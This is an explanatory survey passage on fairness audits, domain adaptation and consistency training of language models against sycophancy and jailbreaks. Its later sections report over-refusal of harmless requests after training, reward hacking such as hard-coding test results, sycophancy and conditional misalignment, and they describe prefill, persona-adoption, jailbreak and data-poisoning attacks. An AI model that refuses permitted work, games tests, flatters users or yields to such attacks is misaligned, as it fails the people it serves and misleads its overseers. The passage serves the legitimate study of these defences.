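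The OpenAI researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and had six of the company's models answer each one under different user names. They then asked a language model to compare two responses to the same message and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which response would go to whom. When the researchers told the language model who had received which response, it rated almost any difference as harmful, even after they switched the labels, so they hid that information.

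Sampling makes single pairs misleading here as well. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose each meaning half the time for everyone, a woman would get education and a man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another 25%. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

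Suppose instead that women get education 60% of the time and men 40%. The forward rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the reverse rate is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the net rate is 0.20, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%. The researchers then average the net rates over all prompts. Although the audit starts from matched prompts, its main result is an aggregate gap, so a stereotype on one prompt can cancel a reversed stereotype on another. The researchers rarely saw reversed stereotypes, so cancellation probably had little effect in this study.

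On random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, but this average hid higher rates on some tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%, while no other model reached 1% on any task. The average quality of responses, including accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly between men and women or between racial groups, so comparing only average quality would have missed the stereotypes in the stories.

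Some differences appear only across many responses, so the researchers also had a language model look for features that were more common in responses to one group, such as simpler language or a female main character. A single pair can't establish such a pattern, since any one story needs a main character of some kind. Human raters agreed closely with the automated grader on gender stereotypes but less well on racial stereotypes and these features, so the results for the latter two are less certain.

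The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred responses. Asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini told Melissa about adults and infants and told Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models and several tasks, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this training. The researchers don't describe the training as a penalty on name swaps. In the example above, the gap closed through both answers becoming correct rather than through levelling down.

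As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, a name swap can't reveal unfairness that depends on differences between groups in writing style or topic.

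## What domain adaptation and data augmentation found

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labeled chest X-rays from one hospital and 10,000 unlabeled ones from a second hospital with a different scanner, and wants a model that works at the second hospital. This problem is called *unsupervised domain adaptation*. The labeled images come from the *source domain* and the unlabeled ones from the *target domain*, and the cue is which hospital an image came from. No patient appears in both sets, so the developer must either match the two populations or create pairs by altering images. Most of the research described here dates from 2007 to 2022 and used image classifiers far smaller than current models.

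### The bound behind matching populations

Ben-David and colleagues supplied the theory in 2007. As Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, they proved that, apart from sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + distance between domains + joint error

Two classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other. The distance is the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers the developer might choose. The *joint error* is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier can achieve. With a source error of 5%, a distance of 10 percentage points and a joint error of 2%, the target error is at most 17%.

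The developer can estimate the source error and the distance without target labels, but not the joint error. Many methods therefore reduce the first two and rely on the joint error staying small. The classic example is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), introduced by Ganin and colleagues in 2016. It uses the adversarial training described earlier, with the domain as the cue. At each step, a classifier learns to label the source images, while the encoder learns both to help that classifier and to stop the adversary from distinguishing source images from target images.

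This often works. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested DANN on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, using each in turn as the source. DANN raised average target accuracy from 77.2% to 93.2%. On the harder task of moving from synthetic to real images, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 61.9%.

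### Matched representations with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues show how the method can fail with an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are labeled 1 if they are above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are labeled 1 if they are below 1.5. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both domains, so the joint error is zero. The encoder in the example adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

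| Domain | Input | Representation | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Source | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Target | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Both sets of representations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary can tell them apart. But a source input and a target input with the same representation always have opposite labels. A classifier that is right on every source input is therefore wrong on every target input.

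The bound still holds, because the encoder has raised the joint error. A classifier that sees only the representations has a total error of at least 1, whereas one that saw the original inputs could reach 0. Measuring the joint error requires target labels, so training without them doesn't reveal the increase. But if the developer knew that −0.25 and 1.25 were scans of the same patient, a paired penalty would detect the difference between their representations, 0.75 and 0.25.

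### When one domain has more of a class

Matching populations also causes errors whenever labels are more common in one domain than in the other. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit on the total error using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JS, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. If the representations match exactly,

source error + target error ≥ ½ × JS(source labels, target labels)

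If 10% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second have pneumonia, the divergence is about 0.147 (with base-2 logarithms). The two error rates must then add up to at least 7%.

Zhao and colleagues note that their limit is not always the tightest possible, and simple counting gives a much higher one here. If the representations match, the classifier must flag the same share of patients at both hospitals. A classifier that makes no mistakes at the first hospital flags 10% of patients at each, so it misses at least 40 of every 50 pneumonia cases at the second. A classifier that flags 30% at each has an error rate of at least 20% at both. Either way, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. This is the same conflict between demographic parity and accuracy, with hospitals in place of groups of borrowers.

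When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to adapt between digit collections, target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, even though source accuracy kept improving. The collections contain the digits in different proportions, so the decline fits the theory.

One repair is to match representations only within each class, which is the counterpart of equalized odds. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if this match is exact, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the error rate on the worst source class. But the developer doesn't know the classes of the target images, so the researchers instead give more weight to source images from classes that are more common in the target domain, and then match the weighted source population to the target population.

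To find the weights, they estimate the target frequencies from the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose that on source images it flags 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients, and that it flags 45% of target patients. If b is the share of target patients with pneumonia, and the classifier makes the same mistakes there,

0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.45

so b = 0.5. Each source image with pneumonia then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each healthy one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

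The table gives average target accuracy. For the unbalanced tasks, the researchers discarded 70% of the source images in half the classes. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in several styles.

| Method | Digits | Digits, unbalanced | Office-Home, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2% | 75.7% | 51.3% |
| DANN | 93.2% | 83.2% | 51.8% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 94.9% | 92.5% | 57.6% |
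| DANN with true weights | 95.3% | 94.5% | 60.9% |

On unbalanced Office-Home, ordinary DANN hardly improved on no adaptation. On digits, almost all of the benefit came from weighting the adversary's loss. Weighting only that loss, with the true weights, raised accuracy on the unbalanced task to 94.4%, while weighting only the classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%. These figures are the best test accuracy at any point in training, so they don't show DANN's later decline.

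### Matching the wrong classes

Even with correct class frequencies, matching the two populations doesn't ensure that each class is matched to itself. If 3s and 8s are equally common in both domains, an encoder could place target 3s among source 8s and target 8s among source 3s, and the populations would still match perfectly.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove that when the source error and the distance between the source and target representations are both zero, the target error equals how often the true source and target labels disagree for the same representation. Depending on the data, training can drive this disagreement to zero or to its maximum. They also construct an ambiguous case with two solutions that are equally good on the training data, only one of which classifies the target correctly.

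They then tried to push real methods toward the wrong solution. They added mislabeled target images, up to 10% of the target set's size, to the labeled source data. They labeled each digit in these images as the next one, so a 1 was labeled 2. DANN's accuracy when adapting from MNIST to USPS fell from 92% to 1%, and a map of its representations showed target 1s among source 2s. Reweighting did not reliably prevent this kind of failure. On one task with photographs of office objects, the accuracy of the weighted version of DANN fell from 68% to 16%.

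Some of this damage would probably occur in any classifier, because the only labels it had for target images were false. Mislabeled source images did little harm to DANN on the same digit task. Still, the attack shows that a small amount of wrong information can determine which classes line up, and that matching the populations doesn't correct the mistake.

### Learning from altered copies

The paired approach uses changes to an input that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a developer might crop a photograph or change its colors, then train the model to treat the original and the altered copy alike. Computer vision researchers call this *consistency regularization*, and it became a standard way to learn from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones.

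*FixMatch* (2020) is a simple version. The model classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabeled image. If the predicted class has a high enough probability, it becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy of the same image. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a prediction of "cat" with probability 0.97 would become a label, but one with probability 0.6 would not. According to *DoubleMatch* (2022), the confidence threshold comes from a slightly earlier method, unsupervised data augmentation (UDA).

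FixMatch replaces a probability of 0.97 with certainty, much like training on answers sampled at temperature 0. This matters less for photographs with one correct label than for open-ended text. But if the confident answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error on the altered copy.

A developer could also add altered copies to labeled training data without a consistency penalty. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) compares the two methods in linear regression. Suppose inputs have 100 dimensions and the alterations vary 60 of them. With enforced consistency, the model only has to learn the other 40, and its expected error is proportional to 40 divided by the number of examples. Without it, the 40 is replaced by a number between 40 and 100, depending on the alterations. Ordinary training on the same copies could therefore need up to 2.5 times as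 many examples to reach the same error.

### Keeping or discarding the pairing

*Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two targets almost directly by training networks on original images and altered copies with different penalties. One penalized the squared distance between the model's outputs for each image and its copy. Two others penalized differences between the originals as a group and the copies as a group, using either an adversary or an estimate of the earthmover distance.

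The table shows results for rotation. The networks were trained on images at 0 and 60 degrees and tested at five angles from 0 to 60. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly at every angle. The invariance score is the share of an image's nearest neighbors, among rotated images of the same class, that are copies of that image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs.

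| Penalty | MNIST, worst-case accuracy | MNIST, invariance | CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy | CIFAR-10, invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 58.3% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Squared distance within pairs | 95.1% | 65.4% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
| Adversary | 93.2% | 39.3% | 47.7% | 54.5% |
| Earthmover distance | 92.3% | 48.7% | 49.4% | 55.7% |

On MNIST, the paired penalty had a small advantage in accuracy and a large one in invariance. Both population penalties scored lower on invariance than no penalty, also when the researchers altered texture or contrast. On CIFAR-10, the differences were mostly small, and when the researchers altered contrast, the earthmover penalty had a higher invariance score than the paired one, 74.6% against 71.3%.

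The invariance score exaggerates some differences because a model must also keep images of the same class apart to score well. A classifier that gave every 7 the same output at every angle would be perfectly invariant, but it could score badly because a rotated 7 would be no closer to its own copies than to any other 7. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it is only a few points higher with pairs.

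*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2022) reports larger differences on a test with misleading colors. The digits' color matched the label 90% of the time in training but had the reverse relationship in testing. Random label errors limited the achievable accuracy to 75%. Adding recolored copies without a penalty left accuracy no better than a coin flip, while penalizing differences within pairs raised it to about 72%. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every group, reached 68% in its best published result. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair, since that method doesn't use information about which images belong together.

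### When no one knows the true pairs

Sometimes a developer has no data from the target domain, not even unlabeled data, and has to train on several other domains and hope the model works on the new one. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) show in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that matching within classes can fail here too.

Their example can be restated with scanners. A patient is sick if a certain measurement is above zero. Hospital 1's scanner adds 1 to every measurement and Hospital 2's adds 2, and each image records how much was added. Sick patients happen to have true values from 1 to 3 at Hospital 1 and from 0 to 2 at Hospital 2, so their readings run from 2 to 4 at both. Healthy patients' readings run from −1 to 1 at both. The raw reading therefore satisfies the within-class requirement, and a cut-off of 1.5 on it classifies everyone correctly.

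At a third hospital, whose scanner adds nothing, sick patients have readings from 0 to 2, and the same cut-off misses 75% of them. Subtracting the scanner's contribution would work everywhere. But within each class, the corrected values differ between the first two hospitals, so penalizing within-class differences would push the model away from using those values. The right pairs to match are scans of the same patient, or of patients with the same true value.

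Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that predicted the label only in training and a complicated feature that predicted it everywhere. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy on the new domain. Six methods that matched populations, three of them within classes, reached 53.0% to 64.7%. Matching pairs of inputs with the same value of the complicated feature reached 77.8%, but choosing those pairs requires knowing which feature to keep, and a developer would seldom know that.

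MatchDG, Mahajan and colleagues' method for guessing pairs, first pairs images of the same class from different domains at random. It trains a representation that brings paired images together and pushes different classes apart, then pairs each image again with its nearest neighbor of the same class in another domain. It repeats these two steps until the pairs are stable, then trains a classifier with a penalty on differences between paired images.

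They tested it on digits rotated by 0 and 90 degrees after training at other angles.

| Method | Trained at five angles | Trained at two angles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 59.7% |
| Random pairs within a class | 93.4% | 63.8% |
| MatchDG | 95.1% | 69.7% |
| True pairs | 96.0% | 80.4% |

With two training angles, guessed pairs gave about half the benefit of true pairs. In a check on the digits, only 29% of the pairs guessed by MatchDG were exact matches, so a pair can help even when the match is only approximate.

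The results on real chest X-rays were less encouraging. The researchers shifted the healthy patients' training images downward to create a misleading cue. When one collection was the new domain, MatchDG raised accuracy from 55.1% to 58.2%, and also pairing images with altered copies of themselves raised it to 64.3%. On another collection, neither version improved on the 60.9% that ordinary training reached.

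### Where alterations fall short

An altered copy is easy to make, but someone has to know that the alteration preserves the label. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. If an editor removes one of two zebras from a photograph, the answer to "How many zebras are there?" should change, and penalizing the model for different outputs would teach it to ignore the edit.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues match the losses on the two inputs instead of the outputs. The model must be about as confident in "2" for the first photograph as in "1" for the second. This method needs a correct label for both images, so it can't use unlabeled ones. On questions whose answers changed after such edits, a model trained to match losses got 72% of the questions it had answered correctly for the original image right for the edited one too, compared with 56% for training on the edited images alone and 35%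 for matching outputs.

The method also helped when the edit removed an irrelevant object, which should have left the answer unchanged. The share of answers that changed fell from 8.6% with ordinary training to 6.3%, and accuracy rose slightly. A stronger penalty could raise consistency to 98%, but it lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

Pairs also cover only the changes a developer thought to include. Huang and colleagues trained models on digits rotated by less than 30 degrees and tested them at every angle. Rotated copies helped, and two of the consistency penalties helped further, though too much weight on either reduced accuracy. When the training rotations covered the full circle, no penalty did better than the copies alone. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier for color photographs on rotations of up to 60 degrees. It averaged 71% accuracy on photographs rotated up to 60 degrees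 in either direction, but 53% over the full circle.

Rotation is easy to simulate, but a developer may not know all the ways two hospitals' scanners differ, let alone how to reproduce those differences by altering images. Unlabeled images from the second hospital already contain the differences, so DANN can train on those images without anyone describing how the scanners differ.

### Combining pairs with group frequencies

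*ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses both kinds of information. Like FixMatch, it uses the prediction on a lightly altered image as the target for heavily altered copies, but it first corrects that prediction so that the model's average predictions match the class frequencies in the labeled data. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes the correction as multiplying each class's probability by the class's frequency in the labeled data and dividing by the model's average prediction for that class.

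Suppose half of the labeled images show cats and half show dogs, but the model's unlabeled predictions average 80% cat. For an image with probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the correction gives

cat: 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375

dog: 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1

Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.27 and 0.73, so "dog" is now the most likely label for the heavily altered copies. The group statistic keeps the model from drifting toward one class, and the pairs determine how it treats each image. The correction would do harm if the unlabeled images really were 80% cats, for the same reason that DANN fails when label frequencies differ.

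With 250 labeled images from CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch reached 93.73% accuracy. Its predecessor, MixMatch, needed 4,000 labels to reach 93.58%. ReMixMatch made several changes, including stronger image alterations and an additional training task, so the comparison doesn't show how much the frequency correction contributed.

### Whether ignoring the domain helps on new ones

By 2021, benchmark results had cast doubt on the value of domain invariance. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no existing method clearly beat ordinary training on realistic tasks. To find out why, Galstyan and colleagues measured how well simple classifiers could recover the label and the domain from a model's representations.

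On artificially colored digits, most methods made the training domains indistinguishable but not the new ones, and their error on new domains usually exceeded 80%. The one method that made all the domains indistinguishable had an error of 9%.

The result was different for tissue images from five hospitals, where the task was to detect tumors at a hospital absent from training. As networks became less able to distinguish hospitals, their representations of images from new hospitals often became less useful for finding tumors. Ordinary training from scratch had an error of 28.7% at the test hospital. Galstyan and colleagues also took a network already trained on everyday photographs, froze its representations and trained only a final classifier on the tissue images. The error fell to 7.7%, even though the hospitals were still easy to tell apart from the frozen representations. The earlier training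 on photographs probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the result shows that a model can work well in a new domain even when its representations still distinguish the domains.

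## Results of training language models on paired prompts

Prompts are easier to pair than photographs, and researchers have developed three main ways of training language models on such pairs. All three train the model to behave on the wrapped prompt as it does on the clean one.

### Three training methods

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the wrapped prompt, p₀ is the model before training, and p is the model being trained.

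*Bias-augmented consistency training*, or BCT, works on the model's words. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from inventing reasons for whatever answer the prompt hinted at. The developer takes three steps:

1. Ask the original model the clean question and save its answer y, including any written reasoning.
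2. Add the cue to the question.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped question.

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens of y), where y comes from p₀(· | x)

Suppose the saved answer is "A", and the user's hint lowers the model's probability of A from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. If the hint had no effect, the loss would be about 0.11.

Chua and colleagues chose the hinted answer at random, so the hint was sometimes right. If every hint had been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid the user's suggestion rather than ignore it.

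*Activation consistency training*, or ACT, works on the model's internal activations. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds something to that list. Irpan and colleagues record the lists while the original model reads the clean prompt, then train the model to produce the same numbers while it reads the wrapped prompt:

loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

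Here h is the list for one token at one layer, h₀ is the original model's list, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. The shared tokens are the longest ending that both prompts have in common. For example, when a sentence about a math expert's opinion comes before a question, the shared tokens are the question. In early trials, matching all positions made the model behave erratically. ACT never uses the model's answers.

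The researchers first checked whether matching activations would help. They overwrote the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with those from the clean prompt as it processed each wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they trained ACT on every layer.

*On-policy consistency training*, or OPCT, is the method of Han and colleagues described earlier, in which a frozen copy of the model scores the model's own answers. The loss adds up the log ratios for all the tokens of an answer:

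loss = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)], where y comes from p(· | x′)

BCT trains on a fixed set of saved answers, while OPCT corrects the answers the model currently generates, including bad behaviors that develop during training. OPCT requires more computation because the model must keep generating new answers and the copy must process all of them.

### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

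Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, to resist jailbreaks. They compared BCT and ACT with direct preference optimization (DPO) and ordinary fine-tuning. DPO makes the clean-prompt answer more likely and the model's actual answer to the jailbreak less likely. The ordinary fine-tuning used answers written by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

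| Training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks on ClearHarm, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. ACT stopped fewer attacks and caused fewer of these refusals. The harmless prompts were all chosen because they look harmful, so refusals are more common in these tests than they would be for ordinary users. The tests are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts. The changes on XSTest are within the margin of error, but BCT's 25-point drop on WildJailbreak is far outside it.

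The harmless WildJailbreak prompts are written in the style of jailbreaks. A model that ignored the jailbreak wrapper would answer them as readily as it answers plain harmless requests. The model didn't, possibly because the correct response in every training pair was a refusal. The rule "refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak" fits that data as well as "ignore the wrapper" does, so BCT may have taught the model to refuse when it detects a wrapper. If the training data also included harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, with helpful answers as targets, the refusal rule would no longer fit.

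Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out the examples that developers normally use to prevent excessive refusals, and they expect that adding them would reduce the problem. Other BCT settings gave weaker protection but also caused fewer excessive refusals. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, had a better trade-off even without the added examples. BCT cut its attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak and stayed at 93.0% on XSTest.

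BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% after training with either method. Its accuracy on plain questions rose by 1 to 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash already avoided the suggested answer 86.0% of the time. BCT raised this to 89.2% but lowered accuracy on plain questions by 1.2 points, while ACT raised it to 86.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

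Training on an older model's answers hurt performance when that model was much weaker. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on sycophancy answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Jailbreak answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash did no such damage, and the resulting model answered more harmless WildJailbreak prompts than the BCT model did. In their blog post, Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall, mainly because it keeps training simple.

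### Correcting the model's own answers

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT-style fine-tuning on three models for each task. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning and 8.1% after OPCT.

Both methods cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 4%. The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever it obtained harmful content. Such attackers succeeded on about 97% of the test behaviors against undefended models. Against models trained with BCT, they succeeded on roughly 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% for OPCT. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the two methods were about equally robust, but BCT caused many more unnecessary refusals. OPCT's advantage in robustness is therefore clear on one model and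 small or absent on the other two.

OPCT preserved the models' other abilities much better than fine-tuning did on tests of science questions, instruction following and mathematics. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three, while the OPCT version kept much of its ability. After sycophancy training, fine-tuning lowered the same model's scores by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the originals. Fine-tuning did not beat OPCT by more than the margin of error in any combination of task, model and test.

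Fine-tuning on pairs doesn't always cause losses this large. When Irpan and colleagues used BCT to train against sycophancy, accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. Chua and colleagues used ordinary instructions with the model's own responses for half of their training data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for following instructions rose from 8.35 to 8.41 out of 10. Without the ordinary instructions, the score fell to 8.25. The severe losses in the OPCT study were concentrated in gpt-oss-20b, so they may depend on the model or the training settings as much as on the method.

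Han and colleagues also tested the safety-awareness training described earlier, which covers facts such as the danger of uncut cherry tomatoes to children under two. OPCT beat fine-tuning on two models and matched it on the third when the hazards came from subject areas absent from training. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions about similar subjects fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it refused too often.

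### Matching outputs and matching activations

BCT and ACT both reduce sycophancy, but they change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on one loss at a time and tracked both. During BCT, the model's activations on the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even though it was being trained to give both prompts the same answer. During ACT, the BCT loss barely fell. Using the two methods together on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same results as BCT alone, possibly because BCT's larger training signal outweighed ACT's.

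Gautam and colleagues added two more internal targets. *MLP consistency training*, or MLPCT, compares activations inside the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. *Attention consistency training*, or AttCT, compares attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier token:

MLPCT loss = average of 1 − cos(m(x′), m₀(x))

AttCT loss = average of JS(a(x′), a₀(x))

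Here m is a list of feed-forward activations, a is a set of attention weights that add up to 1, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the previous section. The cosine of two lists is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. If the activations were (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (2, 4) on the wrapped one, the MLPCT loss would be zero, while a squared distance like ACT's would be 1 + 4 = 5.

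Training on any one of the three internal targets also reduced the losses for the other two, while BCT mainly reduced its own loss. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT changed Gemma 3 4B's activations in similar directions, while BCT changed them in a different direction. The change seems quite concentrated. On questions where an internal method had corrected a sycophantic answer, Gautam and colleagues copied a single activation from the middle of the trained network into the untrained one, which recovered 78% of the improvement.

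The new targets worked well against sycophancy. On average across five models, AttCT reduced the aggregate gap on one set of new questions to 1.9% of its original size, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did much better than BCT on that set.

### Faults that develop in the reply

In a *prefill attack*, someone writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial", and the model continues from there. Language models read from left to right, so words added to the reply cannot change a model's activations on the prompt. ACT and AttCT therefore have no difference to correct. BCT compares predictions within the reply, where the attack has its effect.

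Gautam and colleagues measured how much prefills increased compliance with 50 harmful requests. BCT reduced the increase from 52 percentage points to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 points to zero on Gemma 3 27B. After AttCT, the increase was 46 points on Llama and 36 on Gemma, and after ACT it was 50 on Llama and 80 on Gemma. The BCT training data also included some ordinary examples of refusals, so the paired prompts may not account for the whole reduction.

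A second attack fills the prompt with harmless facts about a person's life until the model adopts that person's identity. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs of prompts, one with facts about Hitler and one without, then tested it with facts about 44 real and fictional people. An automated judge scored the safety of its answers from 0 to 100, including answers about what it would do as ruler of the world. The table shows results with 32 facts in the prompt.

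| Training | Adopts a harmful identity | Safety score, harmful people | Safety score, harmless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |

BCT gave the same result when the training facts were about Gandhi, so the model had not simply learned to reject Hitler. The 19 training questions included all four test questions, so the perfect scores show that the training carried over to new people but not whether it would carry over to new questions.

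BCT also worked when a model's replies became frustrated over a long conversation. After a user rejected 20 answers in a row, Gemma 3 27B's replies showed high distress in 62% of conversations about everyday requests and 89% of those about puzzles. BCT reduced both figures to zero, while under all three internal methods they were between 85% and 95%. No single phrase causes this behavior, so the internal methods had no wrapper whose influence they could remove.

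*Conditional misalignment* is misbehavior that appears only when a trigger is present. It can result from inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples with an added instruction that openly describes the bad behavior. The model is meant to associate the behavior with the instruction and behave well without it, but restoring the instruction, or something like it, can bring the behavior back. Gautam and colleagues treated the instruction as the wrapper and trained three such models to respond to prompts with the instruction as they did to the same prompts without it. Misbehavior under the original instruction fell to nearly zero, and it also fell under paraphrases of the instruction and indirect references to it.

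In a blog post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues use these results to recommend matching internal states when a removable wrapper causes the fault, and matching outputs when the fault develops over the reply or the conversation. In the abstract of their conference paper, they write more generally that consistency is useful only when its target suits the structure of the fault. The blog post's rule explains the prefill results well but the jailbreak results less well. A jailbreak is usually a removable wrapper, yet BCT protected Gemini 2.5 Flash much better than ACT did.

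### Models that start out misaligned

Paired training copies behavior from one prompt to another, so it can also copy bad behavior. Africa and Mani tested this on 108 *model organisms*, models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave in a known way. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave each organism one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: cheating on how a task is scored, for instance by hard-coding the expected results of a software test.
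- *Emergent misalignment*: broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Two of them, BCT and ACT, use pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. The other five create new training answers from the model's own outputs, for example by picking its most confident answer out of three or asking it to improve a draft. The table shows how much each method changed the rate of misbehavior and the share of 20 runs in which that rate fell.

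| Fault | BCT, change in points | BCT, runs improved | ACT, change in points | ACT, runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | 95% | −55.2 | 100% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | 95% | −17.2 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | 70% | +9.5 | 30% |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | 35% | +18.8 | 10% |

ACT and BCT both greatly reduced reward hacking and clearly reduced emergent misalignment. However, ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT also increased sycophancy, but the increase was not statistically significant. The methods without pairs followed a similar pattern, and only a quarter of runs across all seven methods reduced sycophancy.

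Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behavior that is already stable and weakens behavior that varies. The sycophantic models nearly always used the same template of praise and agreement, while the reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. The training answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

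Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with consistency. When Africa and Mani retrained each organism on one of its own answers to each prompt, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. They conclude that fine-tuning on self-generated text explains much of the improvement from the five methods that don't use pairs. It can't easily explain the reductions of about 50 points under BCT and ACT, and their supporting experiments mostly tested those five methods.

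The paired methods may have a simpler explanation, which is that they move a model's behavior on wrapped prompts toward its behavior on clean ones. If a model misbehaves on 10% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped ones, this training would bring the 60% down toward 10%. The same training would increase misbehavior on wrapped prompts if the model misbehaved on 60% of clean prompts and 40% of wrapped ones.

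This is also why the sycophancy result doesn't contradict Irpan and colleagues. They started with normally trained models, whose answers to clean prompts were rarely sycophantic, and for jailbreaks they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. Africa and Mani note that their organisms were sycophantic from the start, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. They also found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in organisms built from base Llama models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in those built from versions already trained as helpful assistants.

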